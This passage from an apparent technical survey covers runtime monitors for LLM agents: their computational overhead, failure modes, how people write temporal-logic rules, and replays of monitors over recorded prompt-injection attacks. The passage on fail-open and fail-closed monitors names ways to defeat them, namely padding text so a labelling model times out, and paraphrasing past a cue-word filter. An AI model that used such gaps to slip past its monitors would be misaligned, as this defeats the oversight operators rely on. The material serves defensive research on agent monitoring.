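Some rules require the monitor to run a search instead of a lookup. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. One of their rules forbids keeping a record anywhere that is connected to an unauthorised partner by a chain of open channels. They argue that no fixed MFOTL formula can express this rule for networks of every size, because a chain may have any number of links. A programmer could list all the paths in a known network, but the list would go out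 of date when the agent opened a new channel. Their monitor instead runs a shortest-path search at each call that moves a record or changes a route.

Monitoring ordinary software can take a lot of memory when the monitor keeps state for each object. In *RV-Monitor*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues ran 14 Java benchmark programs under 179 rules for using Java's standard library. One rule forbids changing a map (a table of keys and values) while the program is stepping through its contents. The monitor needs a separate instance for each combination of map, collection and iterator, and a real program can create millions of these. In JavaMOP, RV-Monitor's predecessor, the main bottleneck was the memory used by the lookup tables that connect events to instances. RV-Monitor shares references between rules and merges tables within each rule.

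With all 179 rules active, the programs took 140% longer on average under RV-Monitor and 364% longer under JavaMOP. Most of the gap comes from a single program, xalan, whose overhead was 2,968% under JavaMOP and 97% under RV-Monitor. Without xalan, the averages are 143% for RV-Monitor and 163% for JavaMOP. Luo and colleagues argue that xalan is a fair test of memory use, which seems right, but programs that create fewer short-lived objects should gain less from RV-Monitor. The overhead of one program, fop, rose from 300% under JavaMOP to 704% under RV-Monitor, because fop has a single thread and RV-Monitor does extra work to coordinate multiple threads. Implementation can matter even more than the number of rules. Under a third tool, MOPBox, most of the programs could not finish their first round in ten minutes, even with only one rule to check.

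Those percentages are less worrying for agents, which produce events far more slowly. The database program h2 emitted 65.6 million events, and its running time rose from 4.6 to 10.6 seconds. The 1,000 agents would need more than three weeks to make that many calls. However, old instances are harder to clear from an agent monitor. When a Java program no longer uses an object, the garbage collector removes it, and RV-Monitor can discard the matching instances. An agent monitor has no comparable signal that a customer or payee will never appear again, so the operator has to choose an expiry date.

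### Labels and extra model calls

Labels that depend only on a tool's name and arguments take almost no time to compute, but labels that depend on free text can be slow. Suppose a policy has 20 propositions that a language model must evaluate, such as "the manager approved this payment", and the agent takes 500 steps. Evaluating each proposition separately at every step requires 10,000 model calls, which take about 83 minutes if they run one after another at half a second each.

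The amount of reading grows even faster, because a label can depend on everything said so far. If each step adds 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for), rereading the full history once per step takes about 25 million tokens by step 500. Asking the 20 questions separately raises the total to about 500 million. An operator can bring it back to 25 million by putting all 20 questions in one prompt, and to about a million by also showing the model only the last ten steps. However, the short window would miss a payee whom the manager named eleven messages earlier.

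A better way to reduce the work is to query the model only when its answer matters. Alamdari and colleagues point out that progression allows lazy evaluation, in which the monitor skips parts of the formula that cannot affect the result yet. Under the payee rule, the monitor can recognise a transfer by the tool's name and only then ask the model whether a manager approved the payee. If the 500 steps include 12 transfers, the model makes 12 judgements about approval instead of 500. But each judgement covers a long history, and the model has to make it while the agent is waiting to act.

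Kamath and colleagues measured several guards on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent. AgentSpec checks programmed rules, DynaGuard has a second language model judge each action against a written policy, and Agent-C uses the solver. In the adversarial tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids.

| Guard | Time per ordinary task | Peak GPU memory, ordinary tasks | Time per adversarial task |
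|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | 67.7 GB | 28 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 67.7 GB | 25 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 69.7 GB | 50 s |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 81.4 GB | 44 s |

Kamath and colleagues call Agent-C's 44% overhead on ordinary tasks modest and significantly lower than DynaGuard's. Agent-C was only 14 seconds, or 3%, faster than DynaGuard on those tasks, and it was slower on adversarial ones. Its clearer advantage is in memory, because DynaGuard has to load a second model.

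These times cover whole tasks, so they include more than the check itself. A guard also changes how long the conversation lasts. AgentSpec has no second model, yet it added 76 seconds to ordinary tasks and made adversarial ones slightly shorter. The 147 seconds that Agent-C added could include solver time, rewritten tool calls, and work that the unguarded agent skipped by breaking the rules or giving up.

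A refused call costs tokens because the model has to write another one. Agent-C can limit the waste by checking a call while the model is still writing it. If a name or an argument makes the call non-compliant, the system backs up to that point and has the model choose again. This requires access to the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and commercial providers don't offer that. For closed models, Agent-C has to reject the whole call and prompt again. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods, counting average tokens each time the system called on the agent:

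| Tasks | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Back up within the call | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Shop | Reject and prompt again | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Back up within the call | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Reject and prompt again | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

With the second method, the system discarded more than half of the model's output on the airline tasks. Companies that rent a closed model can use only this more expensive method.

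At the other extreme, Kekatos and colleagues report a mean of 5.2 microseconds per event in the evacuation simulation, with 99% of checks taking under 13.3 microseconds. Simple lookups mostly took about 1.4 microseconds, while calls that needed a path search took longer. The timings are for the group's own monitors, running inside the same program on a laptop-class chip, and exclude model and network time. The labels came from recorded markings and a fixed list of cue words, without a language model.

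The 1,000 agents make about 33 calls a second between them, so checks at that speed would use less than 0.02% of one processor core. If each call needed one model judgement that took a second, about 33 judgements would be in progress at any moment. With 20 separate judgements per call, there would be about 670. For language-model agents, model calls are therefore almost always the largest source of overhead, first for the labels, if a model supplies them, and then for new attempts after refusals. In a closed-loop test by Kekatos and colleagues, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. The planner in that test was an ordinary program. If a language model took one second to do a round of planning, that round would last as long as 190,000 of the checks.

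Prediction multiplies this computation. If a monitor samples ten possible continuations of three steps each, at each of 500 steps, the model has to generate 15,000 extra steps, which also need labels.

### Rules that span many agents

To check a rule about one agent's task, a monitor needs only that agent's trace. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep confidential deal information away from its traders. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent may be acting within its own permissions, so the monitor needs a shared record of which agents have seen what.

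Copies of such a record can disagree for a moment. Suppose the agents may together pay a supplier at most $10,000 a day, and two of them each propose a $6,000 payment at the same time. If each monitor checks its own copy, both find a total of zero and allow the payment, and the supplier receives $12,000. To prevent this, the system must make one agent wait while it reserves the other's $6,000. Under *strict consistency*, every check uses the latest state, so agents may have to wait. *Eventual consistency* lets the copies catch up later. Kaptein and colleagues consider it sufficient for most policies, and the commercial system they describe, from the company Kyvvu, uses it. They acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once, but they give no measurements of how often.

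A delayed update does more harm when it withdraws consent than when it grants it. If the monitor hasn't yet received a withdrawal, it lets the agent open a record that is now off limits, and nothing can reverse that. A late grant only blocks an allowed access, which the agent can retry. A designer could therefore let permissions spread slowly but require every monitor to receive a prohibition before the system treats it as recorded.

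Waiting for other machines in a data centre usually takes a few milliseconds, which is short compared with a model call. The wait becomes serious if the system locks the shared record while a language model produces a label. If each label takes one second, a single lock limits the system to one call a second. The fleet makes 33, so the queue keeps growing. Luo and colleagues met the same problem on a shorter timescale in Java, where JavaMOP used a single lock for all its tables. RV-Monitor gives each table its own locks and keeps recent results separately for each thread. An agent monitor can likewise divide the consent rule by person, so checks on different people never wait for one another. The $10,000 limit is harder to divide. Ten monitors could each get an allowance of $1,000 and work independently, but then none could approve a legitimate payment of $6,000.

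The measurements above leave all of this out. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools during a check, and Kekatos and colleagues timed a single thread. The overhead of coordinating a large fleet of agents under shared temporal rules is still mostly estimated.

### When the monitor doesn't answer

A monitor that checks every action can stop the whole fleet if it crashes. The operator has to decide beforehand whether agents then halt (*fail closed*) or continue without checks (*fail open*). A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 86 seconds a day. With the 1,000 agents, the system would block or leave unchecked roughly 2,900 calls a day.

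Kaptein and colleagues hold that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantees, with spare capacity and a block whenever a check times out. Agent-C fails closed on individual calls. It releases a call only if the solver confirms compliance, and after a limited number of attempts it returns an error that has no effect on the tools. Failing closed is riskier when the agent's job is to prevent harm, since the blocked call might be the one that shuts off a pump or pays a bill on the day it is due.

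One compromise is to fail open for reads and closed for payments and messages, but an unchecked read can make later verdicts wrong. If an agent opens a confidential file while the monitor is down, the bit for "has read confidential data" stays false, and the monitor allows the next email once it is running again. After an outage, the monitor has to replay the missed events from a log before its state is reliable. Attackers can also exploit either choice by supplying text long enough to make a labelling model time out. The action then goes through if the system fails open, and work stops if it fails closed.

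Doubtful labels raise the same choice on a smaller scale. Kekatos and colleagues let a call that is suspicious only because of a cue word be either passed to a human operator or refused, depending on the setting. If 1% of the fleet's calls went to people, they would have 28,800 requests to review each day. At a minute each, that is full-time work for 60 reviewers.

### What designers give up for speed

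Many of the fast systems check rules that are easier than the ones their users might want. Kekatos and colleagues include no obligations about the future, so each verdict is final immediately, but their rules can't express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". Agent-C allows rules about later actions and checks them against a trace that must eventually end. It leaves out the "next" operator, though its designers say they could add it.

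Rules often lose their time limits too. When Kekatos and colleagues tried their rules on DejaVu, a monitor whose standard version has no time windows, they had to remove the deadlines. DejaVu then flagged five of the six violations their own monitor had found. It missed an evacuation that had every required clearance but started too late.

Luo and colleagues left out rules that depend on the file system, because files can change without the monitor receiving an event. They also left out a rule that comparisons must be transitive (if *x* ranks above *y* and *y* above *z*, then *x* ranks above *z*), which they considered infeasible to check during a run. Agent-C checks some outside facts by querying the tools' data before each call. This lets it compare a refund with the original payment method, but checking that tool then takes an extra query.

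Moving a check to the start of a task also saves time. Kaptein and colleagues suggest this for policies that depend only on the agent's registered details, among which they include a limit on working hours. But if working hours end at 5 p.m., an agent that starts at 4:59 would pass the check and could still be sending emails at midnight.

Using the fastest method to label text may be the most harmful way to save computation. The evacuation monitor's text checks take only microseconds because they search for a fixed list of cue words, and Kekatos and colleagues concede that an attacker can defeat the list by paraphrasing. A cargo note that avoids every word on it gets through, however exact the temporal rule is.

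## Experiments on writing and reading formal rules

A monitor can be fast, sound and supplied with accurate labels and still enforce the wrong rule, because someone had to write the formula first. Take the sentence "approval must come before a transfer". All four of these formulas look like plausible translations:

- A: □(transfer → ◇approved)
- B: □(approved → ○transfer)
- C: □(transfer → ◆approved)
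- D: □∀p∀a (transfer(p, a) → ◆[0,24h] approved(p, a))

Formula A requires an approval at the same step as each transfer or later, which is the wrong order. Formula B requires a transfer immediately after every approval. Formula C has the order right but ignores who gets the money. Formula D ties the approval to the payee *p* and the amount *a*, and the approval lapses after a day. The table applies them to five complete sessions, each less than an hour long:

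| Session | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pays Acme $500, and then a manager approves the payment | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 2. A manager approves $500 for Acme, and the agent pays it at the next step | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 3. A manager approves $500 for Acme, the agent checks the account number, and then it pays | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 4. A manager approves $500 for Acme, and the agent pays Birch $9,000 at the next step | fails | holds | holds | fails |
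| 5. The agent pays Acme $500, and no one ever approves it | fails | holds | fails | fails |

Formula A accepts only session 1, in which the agent pays first and asks afterwards, and it rejects both sessions that a manager would call correct. It also has the same form as the invoice rule, so a monitor would never reach a final verdict on it during the run. Formula B accepts a payment that nobody approved, because without an approval nothing triggers the rule. Formula C gives the wrong result only in session 4. Formula D gives the intended result in all five sessions, but if the agent paid Acme's $500 bill twice in one afternoon, it would accept both payments, because a matching approval precedes each.

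### Mistakes in writing LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL, using three written surveys and one round of spoken interviews between spring 2020 and spring 2022. The study came out of a research talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first round, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for one another, which gave the researchers a collection of likely misunderstandings. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had already encountered LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

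The later rounds had three tasks. Participants judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, put formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. The sentences were about a panel of three coloured lights or, in the interviews, a toy-like locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. Writing formulas produced the most errors:

| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students thinking aloud, 2022 |
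|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers did better than the students, but they made the same kinds of mistake. Their 28% is also a rough figure, since each of them wrote only two formulas. Here are four of the common errors, carried over from lights to agents:

| What the author wants | What the author writes | What goes wrong |
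|---|---|---|
| Every transfer has a prior approval | transfer → ◆approved | The formula constrains only the first step of the trace |
| The agent pays exactly once | ◇(pay ∧ ○□¬pay) | Five payments satisfy the formula, because none follows the fifth |
| If a manager refuses a payment and the agent then makes it, an alert follows | □((refused ∧ transfer) → ○alert) | The refusal and the transfer have to occur at the same step |
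| No transfer until there is an approval | ¬transfer U approved | A session with no approval breaks the rule even if the agent pays no one |

The missing □ in the first row was the most common error in every group, with 64 cases among 398 answers. It would be a serious error in a monitor, because if the session opened with anything other than a transfer, the formula would be permanently satisfied after one step and the monitor could stop checking.

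Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made the mistake in the second row. They seem to have read ◇ as "at the first occurrence", but in LTL any occurrence will do. The "until" error was even more common on the reading task, where half of the 2021 class and nine of the 11 interviewed students thought that *x* U *y* could hold even if *y* never happened. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two further readings of the same operator. Under the LTL reading, *x* may stay true after *y* becomes true, while ordinary English often suggests that *x* has to stop. "The agent is read-only until a manager approves" sounds as if approval brings write access, but the formula doesn't require that.

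The notation can also cause errors. The 2021 class used Electrum, which writes the operators as English words and uses "after" for ○. Electrum also treated a space between two terms as "and", so "transfer after approved" would have meant "a transfer now, and an approval at the next step", which reverses the intended order. Several students made this kind of mistake. After Greenman and colleagues reported it, the board that oversees the related Alloy language agreed to make such lines syntax errors.

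Some of the 47% reflects vague English more than bad logic. In the 2021 class, 18 of the wrong formulas, about an eighth, were correct under a reasonable reading the researchers hadn't intended. For "Blue will turn on", for example, some students required the light to be off first. The participants also had no solver or simulator to test their formulas, and the students all came from one course with one instructor. An engineer with good tools might do better. On the other hand, the formulas in the study were short, and even some correct ones suggested a misunderstanding. They contained a redundant ◇*y* next to *x* U *y*, as if the "until" did not already guarantee it.

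The article by Greenman and colleagues itself wrongly describes (□Red) U ¬Red as unsatisfiable. The formula holds on any trace where the red light is off at the first step, because the left side of "until" then does not have to hold.

A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, draws on more than 3,000 answers from five surveys over three years. Three of the surveys covered LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that end, as an agent's session does. Writing formulas was again the hardest task in every group. Students on a course about LTLf got 21% and 25% of these answers wrong in two successive years, and attendees at a research symposium on LTLf got 34% wrong. The attendees answered a different selection of questions and had not just had a lecture on the semantics, so their higher error rate doesn't mean that experts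 are worse than students. Students new to temporal logic got 66% wrong before any lecture and 63% wrong after one, though the second test was harder. Judging whether a single trace satisfies a formula was the easiest task throughout, with errors in 2% to 27% of answers.

The end of a finite trace causes errors that do not arise in standard LTL, whose traces are infinite. On an infinite trace, □○red means that the light is on from the second step onwards. No finite trace can satisfy this formula, because the last step has no next step. Formula B has a milder form of this problem, since an approval breaks the rule if it is the last event of a session.

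### Judging what a rule allows

A reviewer who signs off a policy has to decide whether the rule excludes every bad outcome, which is harder than putting it into English. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this skill on signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic with time windows and numeric measurements such as speed or distance. Each of the 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a rule that constrained the blue robots, and the participant had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. If not, the participant had to say whether no plan could obey the rule or a plan that obeyed it could lose.

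Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were mostly right about valid rules and mostly wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Calling such a rule valid is the more dangerous error in a safety review. Siu, Leahy and Mann found a similar tendency when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, where people recognised traces that satisfied a formula more reliably than traces that broke it.

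Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers also looked at 25 earlier papers that had promoted temporal logic as interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

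Everyone in that experiment answered practice questions with feedback, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested a form of training. They gave 55 people ten cases each from a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group only read the rule and answered. A second group had to draw robot routes first, either three winning routes that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". The third group did the same, with a runtime monitor that rejected any route that broke the rule.

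| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback from a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%, so all three groups had learned something about the rules, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had 16 to 18 people, and fewer after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten percentage points. It also lasted a single session, while the classroom studies that favour active learning mostly run for a term or more. The overall average of 65% is not evidence of progress over the previous year's 45%, because the earlier task used different rules and offered three possible answers.

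The routes people drew help to explain their errors. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule. But when the rule was in fact unsafe, people who answered wrongly were *more* likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who answered correctly. They had found three ways to obey and win, and concluded that every route that obeyed the rule would win. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. That is probably the better habit for someone who reviews payment rules, because a few sessions in which an agent pays the right people show little about what else the rule would let it do.

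### Rules written as program code

If the notation is part of the difficulty, programmers might do better in a language they already know. To test this, Teixeira, Miranda and colleagues designed a small language called SIESTA in *Demystifying the Challenges of Formally Specifying API Properties for Runtime Verification*. It extends Java so that a rule can react to calls of a chosen method and read the list of earlier calls on the same object. The list serves much the same purpose as ◆ in temporal logic. The designers expressed 92 of 99 existing rules about Java's standard library in SIESTA.

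Fourteen students with little background in logic had an hour of instruction and a week to write five rules each from the library's documentation. Of the 70 rules, 40% matched the instructors' version exactly apart from variable names, and 64% matched exactly or closely. Another 24% were incomplete. Some of these covered only one of several methods they should have applied to, like a payment rule that checks bank transfers but not card payments.

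One of the near misses shows that a grade is a poor measure of a monitor's correctness. The rule was that a program must not read from a data stream after closing it. The student's check reported a violation if the program had called "close" exactly once, when it should have checked for at least one call, so it would miss a program that closed the stream twice and then read from it. The instructors deducted two points out of 100. In a comment in the published code, they suggested changing the condition to "more than once", which would miss every program that closes the stream a single time before reading from it.

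In a second stage, the students saw JavaMOP versions of the same rules and could revise their work. They changed 33 of the 70. Most of the changes were small, but 13 were moderate or major. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of writing specifications is "largely overstated". The second stage partly contradicts this, because many students had missed something and noticed only when they had another version to compare. The experiment also doesn't show that code is easier than logic, because no group wrote the same rules in LTL and the students could read each other's answers in a shared spreadsheet. Still, comparing a specification with another author's version looks like an easy way to find mistakes.

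### Language models as translators

A company with a long policy manual may prefer to have a language model write the formulas. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) cautions that such translations need accurate human supervision, because the models make errors and hallucinate. This division of labour seems reasonable, since participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But if the supervisor has to notice what a rule fails to exclude, the job is closer to the capture-the-flag task.

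Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, automate part of the supervision. Their system turns a procedural manual, such as a company's rules for business travel, into LTL formulas and a set of constraints on the arguments of tool calls. It uses three language models:

1. A translator reads the manual and the list of tools and writes the formulas.
2. An evaluator makes up test traces and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant with the manual.
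3. An ordinary program runs the formulas on the traces and lists every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator either revises the formulas or contests a label by pointing to the manual. A third model, the orchestrator, settles the disputes that remain.

The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. The evaluator adds a useful second reading of the manual, but both readings come from language models. If the manual says that "large bookings" need approval and both models apply this to bookings above $1,000, the formula and the labels will agree even if the firm meant something else. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of consistency but doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

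Their travel example shows how many separate decisions a short manual involves. An employee must check the distance before booking, may not fly if it is below 500 km, and has to end up with a booking. The first formula uses "weak until" (W), which does not require its second part ever to happen:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y).

This avoids the common error with U. The second formula forbids flights on a route once a check shows that the distance is short. An agent that checks the distance and then stops would satisfy both formulas, so a third must require a successful booking before the session ends.

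Each formula applies to a particular origin *x* and destination *y*. Without these variables, one rule would be too lax, because a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would also clear a booking to Montreal, and another would be too strict, because one short route would ban flights on every route. The formulas also treat Toronto–Chicago and Chicago–Toronto as different routes, so the flight home needs its own distance check. A clerk following the manual might well assume that one check covers the return trip.

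All of these versions are *well-formed*, meaning that a monitor can parse and run them. A formula is *faithful* only if it allows and forbids what the author of the rule meant. How an evaluation scores translations decides which of the two it measures, as the four approval formulas show:

| Way of scoring | Result, with formula D as the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formula parse? | A, B, C and D all pass |
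| Does it give the same result on the five sessions? | A and B agree with D on two, C on four |
| Is it equivalent to D on every possible trace? | Only D passes |

By the second measure, formula C is 80% accurate, although it lets the agent pay the wrong company. Without session 4, it would score 100%. The third and strictest measure is equivalence. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and breaks the other, so a solver can check whether any trace satisfies (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). Greenman and colleagues scored their students' Electrum formulas this way. Comparing only the text would wrongly treat ¬◇(transfer ∧ ¬◆approved) as different from formula C, although the two mean the same.

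Anand and colleagues test the finished system by measuring how well agents comply with manuals in eight domains. The compliance score can be lowered by errors in the formulas, by the agent's errors, or by errors from the model that labels events during the run. A wrong formula would not lower the score if the situation it covers never came up in the test tasks, so a good score can't replace measuring the translation's error rate.

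### Checks on a finished formula

Several mechanical checks can find mistakes after someone has written a formula, whether a person or a model. The simplest is a test for vacuity. Take the faulty alert rule from earlier:

□((refused ∧ transfer) → ○alert).

If each step of the trace holds one event, a refusal and a transfer never occur at the same step. The condition refused ∧ transfer is therefore never true, and the rule holds in every session, even when the agent makes a payment that a manager has just refused. A checker detects this by replacing ○alert with False and testing the formula again. The new formula, equivalent to □¬(refused ∧ transfer), also holds in every session, so the alert requirement makes no difference. The repaired condition is transfer ∧ ◆refused, or a version tied to the payee.

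A vacuity warning doesn't always mean a mistake. A rule about payments above $10,000 never triggers if the agent's payment tool has a limit of $5,000, but the firm may want to keep the rule in case the limit changes. Someone has to review each warning and decide whether the rule is a mistake. A checker that uses only recorded sessions will also flag rules about rare emergencies that haven't happened yet.

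A second check looks for rules that conflict. Suppose one department wants approved payments to go out immediately, and another wants the agent to verify the account number first:

- □(approved → ○transfer)
- □(approved → ○verify)

If each step holds one event, the agent cannot obey both rules after an approval. A solver that only tests whether the two formulas have a common solution will still find one, because any session without an approval satisfies both. The conflict appears when the checker also requires that an approval eventually occurs (◇approved) and that each step holds a single event. A joint satisfiability check must therefore make sure the rules are triggered, as a vacuity check does, because a set of rules can pass the plain test and still block all useful work.

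*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) represents each rule as a contract with two parts. The *assumption* describes what the environment must supply, such as a policy service that returns valid authorisations. The *guarantee* describes what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. A contract is *compatible* if some environment can meet the assumption. It is *consistent* if some behaviour either meets the guarantee or falls outside the assumption. Consistency is a weak condition, because a contract whose guarantee no agent could meet still passes if the policy service can fail. Xiao and colleagues also analyse the whole library of contracts for conflicts.

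An agent may be unable to obey two rules even when some sessions satisfy both. For example, a session can easily satisfy both the payee rule and a rule that the agent pays every invoice within 30 days. But if the manager never answers, the agent has to pay without approval or miss the deadline. A check should therefore test whether the agent can obey the rules *whatever other people do*. The MENTOR system treats this as a game between the agent and its environment, and marks a tool call as unsafe if it leads to an unavoidable violation later. Solving the game before deployment can reveal the conflict, but it doesn't determine which rule should take priority.

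Example traces let the person who wrote a rule help choose its formula without knowing logic. The person looks at a session and says whether it is acceptable. Two well-chosen questions are enough to decide among the four approval formulas. Labeling session 3 acceptable rules out formulas A and B, and labeling session 4 unacceptable rules out formula C. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that uses this method for LTLf. It starts with a pool of candidates that may number in the millions, and each label eliminates every formula inconsistent with it. If every question halved the pool, about 20 labels would reduce a million candidates to one. The user can also explain concerns in ordinary language when a yes or no isn't enough.

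Mutation tests whether the example traces are demanding enough. A program makes small changes to the formula and runs each altered version, or *mutant*, on the examples. If a mutant gives the same results as the original, no example depends on the part that changed. The five sessions in the first table turn out to be a weak set for formula D:

| Change to formula D | Does any of the five sessions expose it? | A session that would |
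|---|---|---|
| Ignore the payee and the amount | yes, session 4 | |
| Ignore the amount only | no | A manager approves $500 for Acme, and the agent pays Acme $9,000 |
| Extend the window from 24 to 48 hours | no | The agent pays 30 hours after the approval |

An author who adds the two new sessions has to decide explicitly what should happen in them, which is probably the main benefit. Some mutants mean the same as the original, so no session can tell them apart from it, and someone may spend time looking for a session that does.

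### Agreement with the author's intent

Each of these checks compares the formula with something people or programs have already written, such as another formula, a set of traces or a list of labels. Those materials are its only other evidence of what the author intended, so a misunderstanding that affects both them and the formula goes undetected. For example, a clerk who believes that a manager may approve a payment afterwards may write formula A and also label session 1 as acceptable. The formula passes that example and is neither vacuous nor contradictory. Greenman and colleagues make the same point about vacuity checks, which a formula can pass even though its author misunderstood the logic. They add that tests against a real system don't always help, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way.

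More examples reduce the risk but can't remove it. Suppose the author has labelled a thousand sessions, the longest 1,000 steps long, and formula D fits every label. A rule that applies formula D only to the first 1,000 steps and then allows anything would also fit every label. So would a version that stops after 1,001 steps, or 1,002. Infinitely many different formulas fit any finite set of labelled sessions. People sensibly prefer the simple ones, but the simplest formula that fits the examples may still be wrong. Without session 4, for example, formula C would fit too, and it is simpler than formula D.

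Comparing a formula with a reference formula has a similar limit, because it can show that the two agree but not that the reference is correct. False alarms in deployed software have shown that published specifications can be wrong too. For legal texts, competent readers may disagree about what the reference formula should be.

Sometimes the author hasn't decided what the rule should require. Mutating formula D would probably not reveal the case where the agent pays a $500 bill twice, because no small edit to the formula produces a rule that limits each approval to one payment. The sentence "approval must come before a transfer" also leaves open whether one approval can cover two payments. The finance director may never have thought about it, and might answer differently for monthly rent than for a supplier's invoice. Formula D allows the second payment in both cases.

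## Tests of monitors on recorded agent runs

Invented sessions can show whether a formula matches its author's intent, but not how often the rule would catch a real agent misbehaving or interrupt one that is doing its job. Measuring those rates requires traces from real agents, with labels for the runs that ended in harm. Several public benchmarks include such traces, and researchers can feed them to a monitor event by event without rerunning the agents. This method, known as *replay*, takes few resources and lets researchers compare rules on the same behaviour.

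### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed three collections of traces through MonPoly. In the first, AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, and in most runs something they read contains an attacker's instruction. The main results use AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The second collection is STAC's 483 attack chains, and the third is 571 records from R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

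Each of the five rules requires approval before one type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. Kekatos and colleagues kept the rules general to see how well a reusable set would work without tailoring. In this table, a run counts as flagged if it violates at least one rule. For STAC, the violation must occur at the harmful last step.

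| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The STAC figure is weak evidence by itself, because the collection contains only attacks and a monitor that flagged every tool call would score 100%. R-Judge has a proper set of safe records, and the rules barely distinguish them from the unsafe ones. Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what the agent wrote, such as a privacy leak or dangerous advice, and rules about types of action cannot detect that.

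AgentDojo's benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs with an alarm, comes from only 123 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (22.0% to 37.8%). The rules also fired on 938 of the 4,749 failed attacks, or 20%, which gives a rough second estimate. Steps towards the attacker's goal may have triggered some of those alarms, and the mix of tasks is different, but the figure suggests that the frequent false alarms are not just due to the small sample.

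### Why the history dropped out

A list of forbidden tool names would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. MonPoly looks for violations of the deletion rule with the formula

destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆approved(a).

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contains an approval, so ◆approved(a) is false at every step, its negation is always true, and the formula reduces to destructive(a). The same happens to the other four rules. A vacuity check would have caught this, because replacing ◆approved(a) with False changes none of the verdicts. A rule is usually vacuous because its trigger never occurs, but here the trigger is frequent and only the exception is missing.

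The results for each kind of task show the effect. An agent with banking tasks has to make payments, so the rules flag nearly every attack and most of the honest work too:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In another 342, the first alarm came at that call, which would still be in time for a gate that checks calls before they run. But some early alarms may have been unrelated to the attack, because a rule that reacts to every payment also fires when the agent pays one of the user's own bills.

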